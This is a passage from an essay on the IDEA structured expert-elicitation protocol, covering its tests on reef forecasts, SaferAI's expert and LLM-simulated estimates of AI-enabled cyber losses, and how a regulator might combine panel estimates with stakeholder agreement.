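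Each panelist first researches the questions and answers them in private. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are, as a percentage, that the truth lies between the two extremes. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The analyst then rescales every range to the same confidence level, often 80%. If someone's best guess is 10 and they are 60% sure the truth lies between 7 and 16, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of 6 to 18.

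Panelists next see everyone's ranges on a chart, under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true value as high or as low as the outlying answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence. Everyone then answers again in private, and the analyst averages the second answers.

One group in the guide estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count per two-minute tow at an Australian reef. The mean of the first answers was 10.16, although all but one member had said 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three members changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

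The median would have been 0.5 or less even before the discussion, so this result is weaker evidence for discussion than it looks. But discussion gave the outlier a chance to explain, whereas a median discounts a mistake and a well-informed dissent in the same way. In the larger study the question comes from, one participant wrote that an answer of 60 had been a slip for 0.6.

### Tests of its accuracy

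That study is the main test with published scores. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, recruited 76 people to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef and randomly divided them into eight groups, which worked by email for five weeks. The researchers could later score 13 of the 14 questions. The table shows the typical group's results, with error on a scale where 0 is perfect and no answer can score worse than 0.31.

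| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's best guess | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of 80% ranges that contained the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Width of the ranges, as a share of the full spread of answers | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The error fell by about 13%, and the ranges came closer to the target of containing the truth 80% of the time. The ranges did not narrow, so the groups became more accurate without becoming more certain. Dalkey's groups, by contrast, converged much more than their accuracy justified. The reef participants were reluctant to change their answers and typically revised only three of their 13 best guesses.

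Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 improved their overall score. But when a group's average on a question changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time, so the gain probably came from a few large corrections. The 18 people who dropped out between rounds can't explain the gain, because the researchers left them out of both rounds' averages. People might have improved simply by looking at the questions again, which can't be ruled out because no group answered twice without feedback and discussion.

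Averaging all 58 remaining participants was no more accurate than averaging a typical group of five to nine. If the same is true of AI risk, most members of a very large panel add to its acceptance but not its accuracy.

The protocol also performed well against both a simple average and a prediction market on geopolitical questions in the tournament series that produced the superforecasters (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017, *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*).

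There is less evidence that it wins acceptance. The guide says workshops usually lead to better "buy-in" than remote exercises. But the people who attend a workshop are already involved, and the reef study did not test whether anyone outside it trusted the results more.

### Nine experts and a model of ransomware

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, used the protocol to estimate how much damage criminals could do with AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

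expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The team first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from incident data. To check that reviewers were not just approving what they saw, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

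The experts then estimated how AI would change the factors. The organizers described a task from a cybersecurity test and asked what each factor would be if this were the hardest task the criminals' AI could solve. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then review them after a workshop run by superforecasters. One model can take up to a month of part-time work, according to the companion paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues' *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The team approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted worked on only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies.

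The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The team checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. A low correlation could mean that the expert was overconfident or knew something the others didn't.

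The team kept these disagreements in the final result instead of averaging them away. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible losses. A simplified example with two factors shows why it matters that all the values in a draw come from the same person.

| | Successful attacks a year | Damage per attack | Yearly loss |
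|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Expert B | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Average of each factor | 550 | $55,000 | $30.25 million |

Forecaster A expects many small attacks and forecaster B expects a few large ones, but they expect the same total loss. Averaging their estimates of the number of attacks and the loss per attack separately, then multiplying the averages, gives a total three times as large as either of them expects. An organizer who sought consensus on one factor at a time could make the same mistake.

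For the other eight models, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists. On the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk was in some cases less than a tenth of the human estimate, so the eight models may understate the danger. In two of them, AI at the level of October 2025 reduces the expected loss, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used for a world without AI, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes.

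Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts can identify which estimate they dispute, which helps more with understanding a disagreement than with predicting losses. Nobody has yet compared the model's totals with what attackers later did.

### Can a simulated panel take the place of a real one?

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace the whole panel, and the organizer who summarizes its answers, with language models. To test accuracy, they needed quantities with known answers, so they used AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the others.

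With the two most advanced models Lorenz and Fritz tried, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the remaining scores. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. Revealing the systems' names restored most of the correlation, so the panel was relying mainly on prior information about which systems are strong.

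This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores, but weaker evidence about the Delphi method or risk. The benchmark test used a single round, with no feedback or revision. SaferAI's team found that further rounds did not improve its simulated experts' estimates. Five versions of one model probably share most of their errors. The ranges the panelists called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

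The simulated panels also agreed on most quantities with three human panels, two on cybersecurity and one on sea-level rise. They differed most where the human experts were least certain. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz traced one gap to an ambiguous question, reworded it and reran the simulated panel, which would have taken weeks with people.

Whether such a panel can be legitimate is a separate question. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a Delphi panel of language models can be reproducible and more transparent than one of human experts, because anyone can inspect the instructions and repeat the exercise. They still recommend that people from outside the AI company look for flaws in its safety argument.

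Repeatability makes a procedure more credible, but legitimacy, as Cash and colleagues use the term, also requires a fair hearing for the people affected. A model prompted to answer as a hospital's security chief doesn't represent any hospital, and it can't resign in protest or defend the result before a parliament. A regulator who relied on such a model would also be using a product of a company it regulates. Simulated panels are better suited to preparation, such as finding ambiguous questions before people spend a month answering them.

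### Four remedies and their costs

One remedy is to publish the first-round answers as well as the final ones, which Sackman wanted Delphi organizers to consider. The IDEA guide asks organizers to publish every panelist's second-round estimate beside the average, so adding the first round takes little extra work. But first answers include slips like the 60 starfish, so they exaggerate disagreement unless the organizers mark which ones panelists withdrew as errors. Code names may not keep panelists anonymous in a panel of nine. Opponents of a policy can also quote whichever extreme estimate suits them.

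Reporting minority estimates and the reasons for them preserves information that an average hides. Organizers need to set a rule in advance for what to report, such as the share of panelists above a stated level and the main arguments of the highest and lowest forecasters. Otherwise they can choose which dissenters to feature. Whatever the rule, some panelists may exaggerate to get mentioned.

Separating questions of fact from questions of responsibility keeps people from lowering a risk estimate because they worry about who will have to pay. The IDEA protocol covers only questions of fact. The separation requires a second exercise, often with different people, and the two kinds of question still overlap.

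Questions that resolve within a year or two give panelists a reason to be careful and give outsiders something to check. The guide recommends test questions as the best check on experts when nobody can observe the quantity that matters. But test questions use up limited time, since the guide also advises asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. A good score may also be weak evidence of good long-run judgment, as the 2022 tournament's results suggest. If organizers use the scores to weight panelists, they may reduce the influence of the people whose presence made the panel acceptable.

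### A regulator who needs an estimate and acceptance

Regulators already face this problem. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks companies to model the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. A regulator therefore can't gain acceptance just by pointing to an approved method.

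Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require companies to let outsiders test new AI models for security risks before release. It needs an estimate of the danger and a process that both the companies and their critics accept. The following steps apply the four remedies to this case.

| Step | Who takes part | What would damage it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the harm, the deadline, the level of risk that triggers the rule and the method of combining answers | Regulator, companies, critics | Knowing the estimates already |
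| 2. Choose the panel | Each side nominates some members, and the regulator adds people with good forecasting records | Treating members as delegates |
| 3. Collect private estimates, hold a discussion, collect private estimates again | The panel and a neutral facilitator | Requiring an agreed number |
| 4. Publish both rounds, with reasons | Regulator | Letting either side edit the figures |
| 5. Decide who must act and who pays | Everyone affected | Reopening the estimate |
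| 6. Score the short-term questions and repeat the exercise | An independent scorer | Changing the criteria after the event |

Suppose everyone agrees in step 1 to require testing if the chance of a defined cyber disaster within three years is above 8%. In step 3 the 12 panelists give final estimates of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30%. The mean is 9% and the median is 5.5%, so testing is required if the panel uses the mean but not if it uses the median. The parties can argue honestly about which to use only before the estimates exist, because afterward each would find good reasons for the one that favors its side.

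Merging the panel's work with the search for agreement would be worse. Suppose the regulator wants a range that at least ten of the 12 members can endorse. The narrowest range that contains ten of the estimates runs from 1% to 15%. It leaves out the two most worried members, much as the 2007 sea-level range left out the contribution from ice that scientists could not agree on. It also includes values above and below 8%, so it does not tell the regulator what to do.

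Agreement on the trigger creates a risk, because panelists who know it can misreport their estimates to get the outcome they want. If the regulator uses the panel's mean, the panelist at 30% can raise it from 9% to 11.5% by reporting 60%, while the panelist at 3% can lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point by reporting zero. Companies would therefore have reason to insist on the median, which is harder to manipulate. The regulator could also ask an independent body to keep the trigger secret until the panel has finished. The negotiators would still know it, so they could not serve on the panel, and they might tell the people they nominated.

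Pursuing accuracy alone can also undermine agreement. A regulator in a hurry might skip step 1 and ask a few excellent forecasters for an estimate. Even an accurate estimate could fail to win agreement, because critics could say that the question left out the harm they care about, and companies could say that nobody asked them what testing costs. Bargaining belongs in step 5, because a compromise on who pays does not distort the forecast.

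Researchers have tested the parts of this sequence separately, but nobody has tested the whole. It is also slow. The reef study took five weeks with volunteers and simple questions. If each of nine kinds of attack took a month, the panel would need nine months, during which the AI systems would change. A regulator could shorten the work by using simulated panels to find the one or two scenarios most likely to change the decision, and human experts to assess only those. The human panelists should not see the simulated answers before giving their own, because people anchor on background figures.

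Step 6 gives all sides a reason to accept a result they dislike, because the result can be publicly proved wrong. The SaferAI methodology paper suggests that if a model predicts AI will multiply damages tenfold and yearly loss figures show no effect, its builders should review their estimates. A regulator could commit to such a review in step 1, before anyone knows which side it will count against.
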